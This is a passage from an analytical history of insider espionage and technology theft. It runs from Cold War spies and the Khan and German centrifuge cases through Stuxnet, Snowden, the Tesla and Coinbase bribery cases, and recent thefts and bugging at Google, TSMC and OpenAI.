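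According to Arthur Hartman, the ambassador at the time, KGB officers later told Americans that they had exaggerated the affair to protect two far more valuable sources, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI (Foreign Service Journal, 2007). Their word alone would prove little, since former KGB officers may enjoy claiming such a trick. But the charges against Bracy failed independently of that claim, years before the FBI arrested Ames.

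The scare still led the embassy to shut down all its secure electronic communications, and officials confiscated its electric typewriters because they assumed that the KGB had tampered with them. They had to take the claim seriously because a night guard could have opened the door. Investigators can list the drawings a suspected machinist handled, but it is much harder to establish what a visitor might have done to the equipment in a room.

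### Jobs and motives among American spies

The Defense Department set up PERSEREC in 1986 because of the Walker case. Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who were convicted of espionage or related crimes, or against whom there was clear evidence. She groups them by the year they started. The table's Top Secret row combines her two highest clearance levels. A main motive is a person's only motive or the strongest of several.

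| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| In military uniform | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Communications or intelligence work | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| Scientific or professional work | 26% | 16% | 27% |
| General or technical work | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| Administrative or support work | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Top Secret clearance or higher | 56% | 42% | 39% |
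| No clearance | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |

Most of the military spies were junior. Of the 69 who began before 1990, 60 were enlisted personnel or warrant officers, and only six were commissioned officers. Armies have far more enlisted people than officers, and Herbig does not calculate rates, so these counts don't show that a private is more likely to spy than a colonel. Low rank often came with high access. More than half of the people who began spying before 1980 held a Top Secret clearance or higher, while only about a quarter did scientific or professional work.

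Lacking a clearance was not much of an obstacle either. Of the 62 people in the study who had no clearance when they began spying, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, as Lee did with Boyce.

The figures leave out the wartime atomic spies. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff 2002), an earlier report in the series, put Second World War cases into a separate database. Any comparison of motives with the 1940s therefore rests on the few atomic sources whose lives are well documented. Most of them, including Greenglass, Seborer and McNutt, held communist beliefs or had family ties to the party. Money seems to have mattered less. Greenglass said he agreed to spy before anyone mentioned payment, and Moscow's offer of extra pay did not sway McNutt.

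Among later spies, money was the most common main motive, especially in the 1980s. Herbig warns that judging motives from published sources is subjective, and many people had more than one. Walker is the clearest example of someone who spied for money. Boyce talked about politics while his partner wanted cash, and Lonetree's case began with a love affair. Johnson's request for asylum suggests discontent more than ideological conversion, though he went on to sell secrets for years. Family mattered in this period too, but Walker recruited his relatives to spy for money, whereas the Rosenbergs had appealed to Greenglass's beliefs.

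The change probably happened in part because the Communist Party circles that had supplied recruits in the 1940s shrank after the war. Background checks designed to find communists would also have missed a man like Walker. The Navy's 1964 check on him turned up only a burglary arrest from his youth.

Few people who spied for money got rich. Among those whose payments Herbig could establish, 35 percent of the first group and 60 percent of those who began in the 1980s received nothing, often because investigators stopped them before they could deliver.

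The kind of secret may also have mattered. A spy who has to explain a bomb must work with his buyers for a long time and answer their questions, which is easier for a believer, but someone selling a key list can leave it in the woods and collect his money. In cases that began before 1980, however, meetings in person made up 63 percent of known delivery methods, and hiding places only 10 percent.

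## 1970s–1990s: Centrifuge workshops and the spread of practical know-how

Someone who steals drawings of a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, still has to build it, whereas anyone with Walker's key lists and the right equipment could read American naval messages immediately. Pakistan in the 1970s and Iraq in the late 1980s both set out to build centrifuges with papers, contacts and advice from workshops in Western Europe.

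### How a gas centrifuge works

The machine's main part is the rotor, a tube of uranium hexafluoride gas that spins very fast around its long axis. The spin presses the slightly heavier molecules, those with uranium-238, harder against the wall. Circulation inside the rotor then carries the lighter gas toward one end and the heavier gas toward the other. One machine enriches only a little gas by a small amount, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), doubling the speed of the rotor's wall multiplies output by sixteen in theory and by about four in practice. But a fast rotor bursts unless its material is very strong for its weight, a long one bends at certain speeds that it has to get through safely, and the bearings must hold it steady with hardly any friction. According to the Federation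 of American Scientists' *How a Centrifuge Works*, better materials, bearings and precision machining made centrifuges practical.

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but had no reliable high-speed bearing. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, introduced one while working in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia, giving the United States the design.

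### Khan, Veerman and the Amsterdam workshop

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, developed its centrifuges from Zippe's work. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a new doctorate, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Modern Diplomacy's *The man who saved the world from Pakistan* (2021) describes his job as translating technical documents for the secret project, whose plant was at Almelo. Because a translator has to read and understand a whole document, compartmentation protected little from Khan, as it had with Koval, who had to know where the radioactive material was.

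Khan copied centrifuge blueprints, and Bhatia's *Ex-colleague spills beans on A Q Khan* (2004) reports that he also stole classified components from FDO's offices. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) considers his knowledge of which companies could supply the parts more important than the technology itself. That seems right for a country with little precision industry, because a blueprint shows what a bearing should look like but not who can make it. Much of what he knew about suppliers was probably ordinary office knowledge at FDO, and a purchasing clerk could have provided it.

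Khan went home around the end of 1975 and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that made the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Some of his suppliers were hard to punish. A Dutch exporter named Slebos was acquitted over centrifuge bearing parts because the government had not told him promptly that the sale was illegal (Lewis, 2006).

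Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, shared an office with Khan and became his friend. He could therefore visit Khan at home, which a security officer was unlikely to do. According to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, Veerman noticed secret documents there and alerted Urenco's management. He had photographed centrifuges for a living, so he presumably knew what he was looking at.

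Veerman's warning reached the Dutch security service, the BVD, which shared it with the CIA. About thirty years later, the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said that Washington had told the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that it could follow him and learn more. His account puts most of the blame on the Americans. The Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) adds that the BVD already knew about Khan when Veerman came forward. If so, the government had even less excuse for what followed.

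The authorities arrested Veerman and questioned him for three days in an Amsterdam prison. He also lost his job, according to The Standard's *The Dutch photographer who exposed Pakistan's nuclear smuggling ring*, a Kenyan newspaper article that relies on Modern Diplomacy. Both outlets admire him, as does the Socialist Party, but whatever the reason for his arrest, it would have discouraged a colleague from speaking up. In 2016 he was still trying to clear his name. A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned on a technicality.

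### Three men from MAN

Iraq started its centrifuge program in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design, but its engineers could not get their test machines to run well. They got help from three centrifuge specialists from MAN New Technology, a Munich company that developed the machines for the German side of Urenco. Two of them had left the company, but the third, Bruno Stemmler, still worked there. The fullest account is *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, published in 2003 by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. It draws on German trials and interviews with the Germans and the Iraqis.

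| | Work at MAN | Why he helped Iraq | What he supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Busse | Head of metal production | Consulting fees; a colleague said his son risked losing his house | Advice on machining and on which firms to buy from |
| Bruno Stemmler | Physical chemist, head of the first uranium separation laboratory until 1972 | Money, and anger at how MAN had treated him | Most of the classified documents, advice, and some parts |
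| Karl-Heinz Schaab | Laboratory technician, 1970–1982 | Orders for his small company | 38 rotors, test equipment, and work on site |

In August 1988 Stemmler arrived at Frankfurt airport for a flight to Baghdad with a bag holding a stack of centrifuge papers 20 to 30 centimeters thick. Dietrich Hinze, whose partly Iraqi-owned company H+H Metalform was arranging the contacts, saw the papers and changed his seat, telling the others that he wanted to get away from Stemmler's smoking. When Hinze later asked whether the papers weren't dangerous, Stemmler replied that they were his own know-how and he could do what he liked with them. The Iraqis used the papers to switch to a much better type of centrifuge.

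Stemmler also visited Iraq's secret test site. As he walked up to the test stands, he could hear that something was wrong with the vacuum system, and he fixed it fairly easily. He said that coating steel parts against corrosion "takes a long time to develop a feeling for", and he expected to spend months in Iraq working on it with the local staff.

### Schaab's evenings in the laboratory

Schaab was the group's support worker. He had built and tested rotors at MAN, and said he left because his superiors used his inventions and kept his name off the patents. According to the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, he had also managed his department's classified files until 1980 and had access to everything in its safe.

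Stemmler brought Schaab in during 1989. Schaab's company made carbon fiber parts, and he hoped for steady orders that would give his employees better work. Iraq first gave him a contract for armored car plates, worth about 500,000 Deutsche Marks, which gave him an explanation for doing business there.

That autumn Schaab sold the Iraqis a set of drawings of an advanced Urenco machine. He described the sale in a 2001 statement for the Institute for Science and International Security. Stemmler had already handed over so many papers that he no longer expected a good price, so he asked Schaab to act as the seller. Stemmler left the drawings in a locker at a Vienna train station, and Schaab took them to a hotel, where he asked for 150,000 DM and settled for 100,000. Stemmler kept only a fifth. Schaab said he had still believed the drawings were for a university research project, which he admitted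 was naive, but he had been worried enough to refuse to carry them across the border.

In April 1990 the Iraqis invited Schaab and his wife on a two-week vacation. On the last three evenings they took him to a laboratory. His test equipment was still in its packaging, so he put it together, and then he and the Iraqis assembled a rotor from parts that he and others had supplied. The first simple tests went well. They then moved the rotor to an Iraqi-built vacuum stand that Schaab thought was poor. The stand leaked too much for the rotor to get beyond half speed, and somebody damaged the rotor by switching the stand off too abruptly.

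Schaab thought the Iraqis had good scientists who knew what they wanted. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the Iraqis lacked mid-level technicians who could turn a design into a series of machining steps. Schaab could do that and also run the machine.

### Colleagues who noticed

Several people at MAN knew what was happening. In September 1988 Stemmler asked a longtime colleague for documents or rejected parts and told him that Iraq or Iran wanted them. The colleague refused and tried to talk him out of it, but then suggested that they both forget the conversation. In January 1989 a supervisor told one of Busse's former subordinates to stop talking to Busse. The man rang Busse, said he was disappointed, and told him to stay away from his workshop.

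Both men behaved decently toward MAN, but neither is known to have told the authorities. Schaab said that MAN eventually reported an approach to one of its employees. In July 1989 the police questioned Stemmler, Busse and Hinze for a day and released them without charge. They questioned Schaab for fifteen minutes and reminded him that he needed an export license. In September he signed an agreement in Baghdad to supply rotors and test equipment.

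*Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* attributes the silence partly to a German dislike of informers after the Nazi period and the East German secret police. Loyalty to an old workmate is a simpler explanation that would also apply in other countries. Coworkers in both the Dutch and German cases were well placed to notice a theft, but Veerman was locked up after reporting one, while the MAN staff who shunned Busse risked nothing. Even when a report reached the German police, they treated it mainly as an export paperwork issue.

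### What the inspectors found, and the sentences

International inspectors pieced together a picture of the program after the 1991 Gulf War. They learned the full importance of the main centrifuge site only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected and Iraq decided to reveal much more. Stemmler had been unable to help them find the site because his drivers had taken a roundabout route, and he placed it in the wrong part of Baghdad.

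Stemmler and Schaab had given Iraq more than 150 classified reports and drawings. Iraq had planned a factory to make 1,000 centrifuges a year, but by January 1991 it had only tested single machines. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* attributes a successful test in 1990 to Schaab's sample rotors. The inspectors thought Iraq was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence, though it had not produced a significant amount of enriched uranium. The CIA did not believe that Iraq had ever built or acquired the advanced machine whose drawings Schaab sold in Vienna.

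The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The estimate covers every enrichment method Iraq was trying, so the Germans would not have been solely responsible for the arsenal. It also assumes that Iraq could have gone from a few test machines to a working plant in a few years, which the record of its workshops gives some reason to doubt.

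Stemmler and Busse died before anyone could charge them over the documents. Schaab received a minor conviction in 1993 for exporting rotors. When prosecutors reopened the case after Kamel's defection, Schaab fled to Brazil, spent 15 months in jail there, and returned in 1998 to plead guilty. In 1999 a Munich court convicted him of treason for the Vienna sale. Most of the drawings carried only the lowest secrecy stamp or none, but the court accepted that together they deserved a higher one.

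The court sentenced Schaab to five years, but he went free because of time already served. German practice spared him the last third of the sentence, leaving 40 months, and the court counted each month he had spent in a harsh Brazilian jail as three, which gave him credit for 45. He also had to pay 80,000 DM in fines and fees, the same amount as his share of the Vienna sale. Michael Rietz, who defended both Schaab and Hinze, says in the Institute for Science and International Security's *German Companies' Deliveries to Areas of Tension* that most German prosecutions over exports of this kind ended in dismissal.

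### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) offer a general explanation for why Iraq needed Schaab when it already had the drawings. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can, such as Stemmler's ear for a bad vacuum. They argue from the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections that building a bomb depends on both kinds. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old papers.

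An article in The Independent cites Los Alamos as an example. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet bomb only partly supports the argument. Moscow had what appears to have been the design in June 1945 and tested its copy four years later, but Soviet engineers also had to make the plutonium, so missing skills can't account for the whole delay. Libya is a better example. It bought centrifuge parts and blueprints from Khan, and according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, a Swiss family also gave it technical training. The family had needed extensive help from Khan's network before it could teach anyone.

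The main objection comes from Kemp, a political scientist and engineer who also co-wrote the 2008 article on centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s machine without foreign help. Wellerstein discusses Kemp's research in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) and agrees that centrifuges are no longer "rocket science". If they are right, a technician like Schaab mostly saves his customers time.

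The Iraqis' account also counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi. They told interviewers that the documents were Stemmler's most important contribution, ahead of his advice. They had learned much from struggling with the old American design, and said that without this experience Stemmler's drawings "might have looked strange". A team can evidently develop some tacit knowledge through its own failures. Lack of skill also did not explain every difficulty in the workshop. Schaab had to explain a simple balancing technique repeatedly, and he later decided that the Iraqis were just afraid of making a mistake. One of their leaders begged him to sign a delivery schedule, saying his superiors would otherwise cut off his head.

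Stemmler used a version of the tacit-knowledge argument as an excuse. He told an interviewer that his papers had done little harm because it was a "long distance from design to a practical machine". He didn't mention that he and his friends were being paid to help turn designs into working machines.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kemp writes about what a state can eventually do with a basic design, whereas Iraq wanted better machines within a few years. A former MAN scientist who read the September 1989 agreement said the Iraqis could not have worked out the list of test equipment by themselves, but could have copied it fairly easily once they had used it. Practical help of this kind is very valuable at the start but becomes less so as the buyer's own staff learn.

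A technician can therefore be more useful than a theorist to a buyer who already has the theory. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Fuchs to answer their questions, so Greenglass's practical details about lens molds were a useful extra. Iraq had trained scientists, money and many drawings, so Schaab helped it more than another physicist would have. He would have been of little use if Iraq had lacked both theory and drawings.

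Selling skill is also riskier than selling documents. A courier can carry a drawing, but Schaab had to go to Baghdad himself several times, and his work left contracts, letters of credit and trip reports that prosecutors could use. Expertise also becomes less useful with time. The Iraqis found some of Busse's knowledge out of date, and Stemmler had forgotten many things.

The Iraqi staff's knowledge was harder to remove than the equipment. The Arms Control Association reported that inspectors had eliminated or converted essentially all of Iraq's prewar nuclear facilities, but that the teams and their experience remained. Many analysts expected the teams to rebuild the program, but American inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that they had not.

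## 2000s–2026: Contractors, factory workers and engineers as a way into computers and chips

Iran, one of Khan's customers, built its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Around 2007 a Dutch engineer reportedly brought a computer virus into the plant along with some ordinary equipment. The intelligence service that had recruited him did not need him to describe or understand the centrifuges, and he may not have known exactly what he was installing.

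Greenglass's handlers wanted him to write down what he knew, and Walker's wanted copies of his key lists. From the 2000s, some recruiters wanted a worker only to spend a few minutes connecting a device or running a program. The program, or outsiders working over a network, could then carry out the rest of the operation.

### The engineer at Natanz

The virus was Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges. One version closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the machines, and a later one changed the speed of the rotors. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, so at first someone had to carry the virus in.

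In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named that person as Erik van Sabben. According to NL Times's English summary of the article, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited him in 2005. He had a technical background, already did business in Iran, and had married an Iranian woman with family there. Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site* adds that he worked for a transport company in Dubai, where he was well placed to get specialist Western equipment into Iran. With that job and those ties to Iran, he would have attracted far less attention than a nuclear physicist.

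Accounts differ on how the virus got in. NL Times reports that it was probably in a water pump, and Cyber Daily reports that van Sabben installed pumps carrying an early version. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral student in Rotterdam, told IO+ that the first version required physical access, for example with a USB stick or possibly a pump. According to iGuRu, Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump account because the information was classified. A USB stick is a simpler explanation. A plain pump has no computer in it, so the pump account makes sense only if the pump came with electronics that somebody connected to the plant's systems.

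The identification also differs from an earlier one. According to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, two journalists in 2019 attributed the job to a mechanic from a front company, whom they believed to be Iranian. They may have been writing about the same man and been mistaken about his nationality, since Cybersecurity Help reports that van Sabben posed as an Iranian engineer.

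Nobody has established how much van Sabben knew. His family said he seemed to panic around the time of the attack. At the end of 2008 he visited his wife's relatives in Iran and wanted to leave after a day. He died two weeks later in a motorcycle accident. De Volkskrant found no sign of foul play. His nervousness suggests he knew he had done something dangerous in Iran, but he may not have known what the program did.

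The Dutch debate has mostly been about whether the intelligence services understood the operation and told their ministers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted independently.

Stuxnet eventually disabled nearly a thousand centrifuges, according to IO+. Van Sabben, if the story is right, delivered code written by programmers who knew far more about centrifuges than he did, whereas the person who drove nails through the power cables at Oak Ridge could damage only what he could reach and recognize. Cybersecurity Help puts the cost of the whole operation at $1 billion, a figure that is hard to check. Even with a budget that large, the planners needed someone with an ordinary reason to be in the building.

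### Snowden and the reach of a systems administrator

In 2013, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret NSA documents on his own initiative. He had worked for the agency in Hawaii as a contractor, first through Dell and then for a few months through the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. For much of that time he was a systems administrator.

A systems administrator sets up accounts, moves files, makes backups and fixes broken machines. Like Koval's job at Oak Ridge, the work requires wide access, because the administrator has to be able to get into any machine that breaks. An administrator who maintains shared drives can often open the folders of a hundred intelligence analysts, each of whom may have permission to read reports on only one country.

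American officials later put the number of documents at about 1.5 million, far more than journalists have published. Unlike Johnson at the Orly vault, Snowden understood much of what he took, but he had not written it or worked on most of the programs it described. Much of his access came from his maintenance work. He later said he had taken the Booz Allen job for the access it would give him.

Snowden said he acted out of political conviction, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid him or asked him for the documents. His case is therefore much more useful for understanding how employers protect their secrets than how recruiters work. The NSA had screened him and was well aware of the risk from insiders, but it still gave a contractor in his twenties this kind of access.

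### The offer to a Tesla employee

In the summer of 2020 a criminal group tried to buy access at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada through its agent Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian. Fortune (2020) reports that on July 16 he messaged on WhatsApp an employee he had met years earlier, a Russian immigrant with no criminal record. Two weeks later he traveled to San Francisco and drove to Nevada, where the two men spent a few days sightseeing.

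Kriuchkov wanted the employee to put malicious software into Tesla's network so that the group could copy the company's data and demand a ransom. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* gives the bribe as $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives it as $500,000. The two figures may come from different stages of the bargaining. The group hoped to extort $4 million, so it was willing to pay the employee up to a quarter of that.

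The employee told Tesla about the offer, and the company promptly contacted the FBI, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of Kriuchkov's guilty plea. Kriuchkov was sentenced to the time he had already spent in jail, followed by deportation. The Tesla employee fared better than Veerman had in Amsterdam because Tesla and the FBI believed him. Their trust in him probably did more to stop the attack than any software on the network.

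The plot became public because this worker refused, so the case doesn't show that most workers do. If he had accepted, Tesla might have seen what looked like an ordinary ransomware attack, and investigators might never have found out how the software got in.

### Photographs of Coinbase customers

The criminals who attacked Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, bought access by bribing customer service workers. Coinbase had outsourced some of its customer service to TaskUs, a Texas company with a center in Indore, India. Fortune (2025) notes that low wages had made such staff susceptible to bribes. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore.

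The criminals bribed support staff for customers' names, addresses and images of identity documents. They planned to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Hack Highlights How Greed Can Overwhelm Cyber Defenses* (2025). Coinbase had noticed support agents gathering customer information.

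A later article in Fortune (2025) describes a class-action complaint against TaskUs, which alleges that workers photographed customer accounts for $200 a picture and that one of them took as many as 200 pictures on some days. Her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports that the plaintiffs estimate the bribes at $500,000 or more, which they compare to a year's pay for more than 100 Indian employees.

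These are allegations from people suing for damages, and the figures are hard to reconcile. At $200 each, 200 pictures would have earned the worker $40,000 in a day, or at least eight years' salary by the plaintiffs' comparison. One picture of each of her 10,000 customers would have cost $2 million. Either the criminals paid less than $200 for most of the pictures, or they spent several times the estimated minimum.

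SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) describes another method, in which the criminals paid workers for their login details and copied the data themselves. They may have used both methods. A company can cancel a stolen login and look up what it was used for. Photographing a screen with a phone leaves no record on the company's computers, although the records of which accounts an agent opened can still expose the agent.

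Coinbase told regulators that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers and could cost between $180 million and $400 million. If the bribes totaled $500,000, the criminals paid about $7 per customer.

### What access has cost

The table compares payments from different periods. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Seller | What the buyer wanted | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Greenglass, 1945 | Sketches and descriptions of the bomb | $850 for all wartime deliveries |
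| Army warrant officer, 1963–64 | Key lists, manuals and parts for a cipher machine | About $131,000 |
| John Walker, 1967–85 | Navy cipher keys | At least $1 million |
| Stemmler and Schaab, 1989 | Drawings of an advanced centrifuge | 100,000 DM |
| Tesla employee, 2020 | One use of his access to the network | $500,000 or $1 million, offered |
| Navy sailor, arrested in 2023 | Defense information | $12,000 |
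| Coinbase support staff, 2024–25 | Pictures of customer records | $200 each, according to a complaint |

The sailor was Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the assault ship USS *Essex*. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*, he sold the information to a Chinese intelligence officer for about $12,000 and was sentenced to 200 months in prison. His case shows that intelligence services still buy the older kind of information from people in ordinary technical jobs.

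The price seems to have little to do with the seller's education. Walker and the Tesla employee attracted the largest sums, and both could offer something the buyer could use immediately. But the Coinbase records were just as easy to use and cost far less. Many support agents could open the same records, so the criminals could approach someone else if one agent asked for too much. The agents' wages were also low. A technician who is one of three people with access to a room could ask for more than one of several hundred support agents.

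An intelligence service doesn't have to recover what it spends, as criminals do, so it can pay more than any ransom would justify. It can also offer things the table leaves out, such as help for a relative. Even the highest price in the table is small compared with the cost to the victim, so budget limits are unlikely to hold a government back.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, carried out the best-documented theft from an AI company. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centers. In May 2022 he started copying confidential files to a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026).

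The files described Google's AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The list of stolen trade secrets does not include model weights. The number of files rose from about 500 in the 2024 indictment to more than 1,000 in the 2025 one. At trial, prosecutors presented over 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

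Ding was also looking for work in China. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that a Chinese company paid him $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock, though Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* mentions only a job offer. He then founded his own company, which claimed in one document to have experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip system and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Like Schaab in Baghdad, he was selling both the papers and his ability to build what they described.

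Google found out in late 2023, after learning that Ding had presented his startup to investors in China. While he was there, an intern had used Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. The intern needed no access to the files to do this small favor.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were part of the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

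On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort." Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today (2026). He is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

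Ding's lawyer argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury evidently disagreed. But if thousands did have access, Google had barely compartmented the files, and a buyer could have approached many other employees.

### The TSMC photographs

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chen Li-ming, an engineer there, left for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which sells chipmaking equipment. He then asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced. They gave him details of the equipment that etches circuits into the chips. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the conspirators photographed and reproduced the material. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron could use the information to improve its machines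 and win more orders.

TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and went to the authorities in July 2025. On April 27, 2026, a court sentenced Chen to ten years. According to Taiwan News, the two serving TSMC engineers who had helped him received three and two years, another TSMC engineer received six years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended term of ten months. The court also gave Tokyo Electron a suspended fine of NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. The ruling was open to appeal, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

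Chen's sentence was ten times as long as Ding's, although the company that stood to gain in Chen's case was a supplier from a friendly country. Differences in law explain part of the gap. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) notes that Chen's case concerned technology that Taiwan designates as core to the nation. To convict Ding of espionage, American prosecutors had to prove he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

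Ding and the convicted TSMC employees were engineers, and their cases are better evidence of what buyers want than of which workers they recruit. The files covered how to make AI chips and run them in large numbers. Most data-center technicians could not have chosen or explained those files, but someone who knew which ones mattered could have sent a technician to photograph them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

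On September 30, 2026, staff at OpenAI in San Francisco found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

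Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

Planting the device did not require much knowledge of AI. According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan asked a chatbot how to build a recorder that would start when people spoke, connect to Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card. The room had no security camera when the device was planted. Cameras elsewhere had filmed him nearby nearly a dozen times in September, and staff found a similar device in a bag that also held his wallet, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*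 (2026).

Those sightings mattered partly because Alfozan had no authority to use the room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A cleaner or a technician who looked after the televisions would have had a good reason to be there, so footage of them near the room would have meant very little.

### Why no technician or guard has appeared

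As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a data-center technician, guard or contractor stealing an AI company's secrets, or tampering with its machines, for an outside buyer. Thieves do steal data-center hardware, but they take copper to sell it, and new parts on their way to a building site hold no model weights. *Thieves Are Now Targeting AI Data Center Construction Sites* (Prada, 2026) reports that investigators recovered two stolen trailers containing $1.3 million of data-center supplies, including copper wire. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an estimate of over $100 million in stolen components since June.

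The lack of cases is some evidence that recruiters rarely approach these workers. If recruiters had made hundreds of clumsy offers, a few workers would probably have reported them, as the Tesla employee did, and at least one report would probably have reached a court. AI companies do expect attempts of some kind. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted the company. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on existing staff. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened.

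Careful recruitment would be much harder to see. Ding exposed himself by advertising his company, and Chen's buyer wanted to use the photographs to sell equipment to the firm they came from. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they took. A technician who copies a drive for an intelligence service and lives modestly does none of these things, and a company that catches him may prefer to dismiss him quietly.

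The older cases suggest how long discovery can take. The FBI arrested Johnson about four years after he reached Orly, Walker about eighteen years after he began spying, and Lipka nearly thirty years after he had sold his papers. Large AI models became the object of a major commercial race only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If someone had recruited a technician in spring 2023 and the case took as long to uncover as Walker's, the arrest would come around 2041.

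## 2026: Which workers an automated AI laboratory still needs

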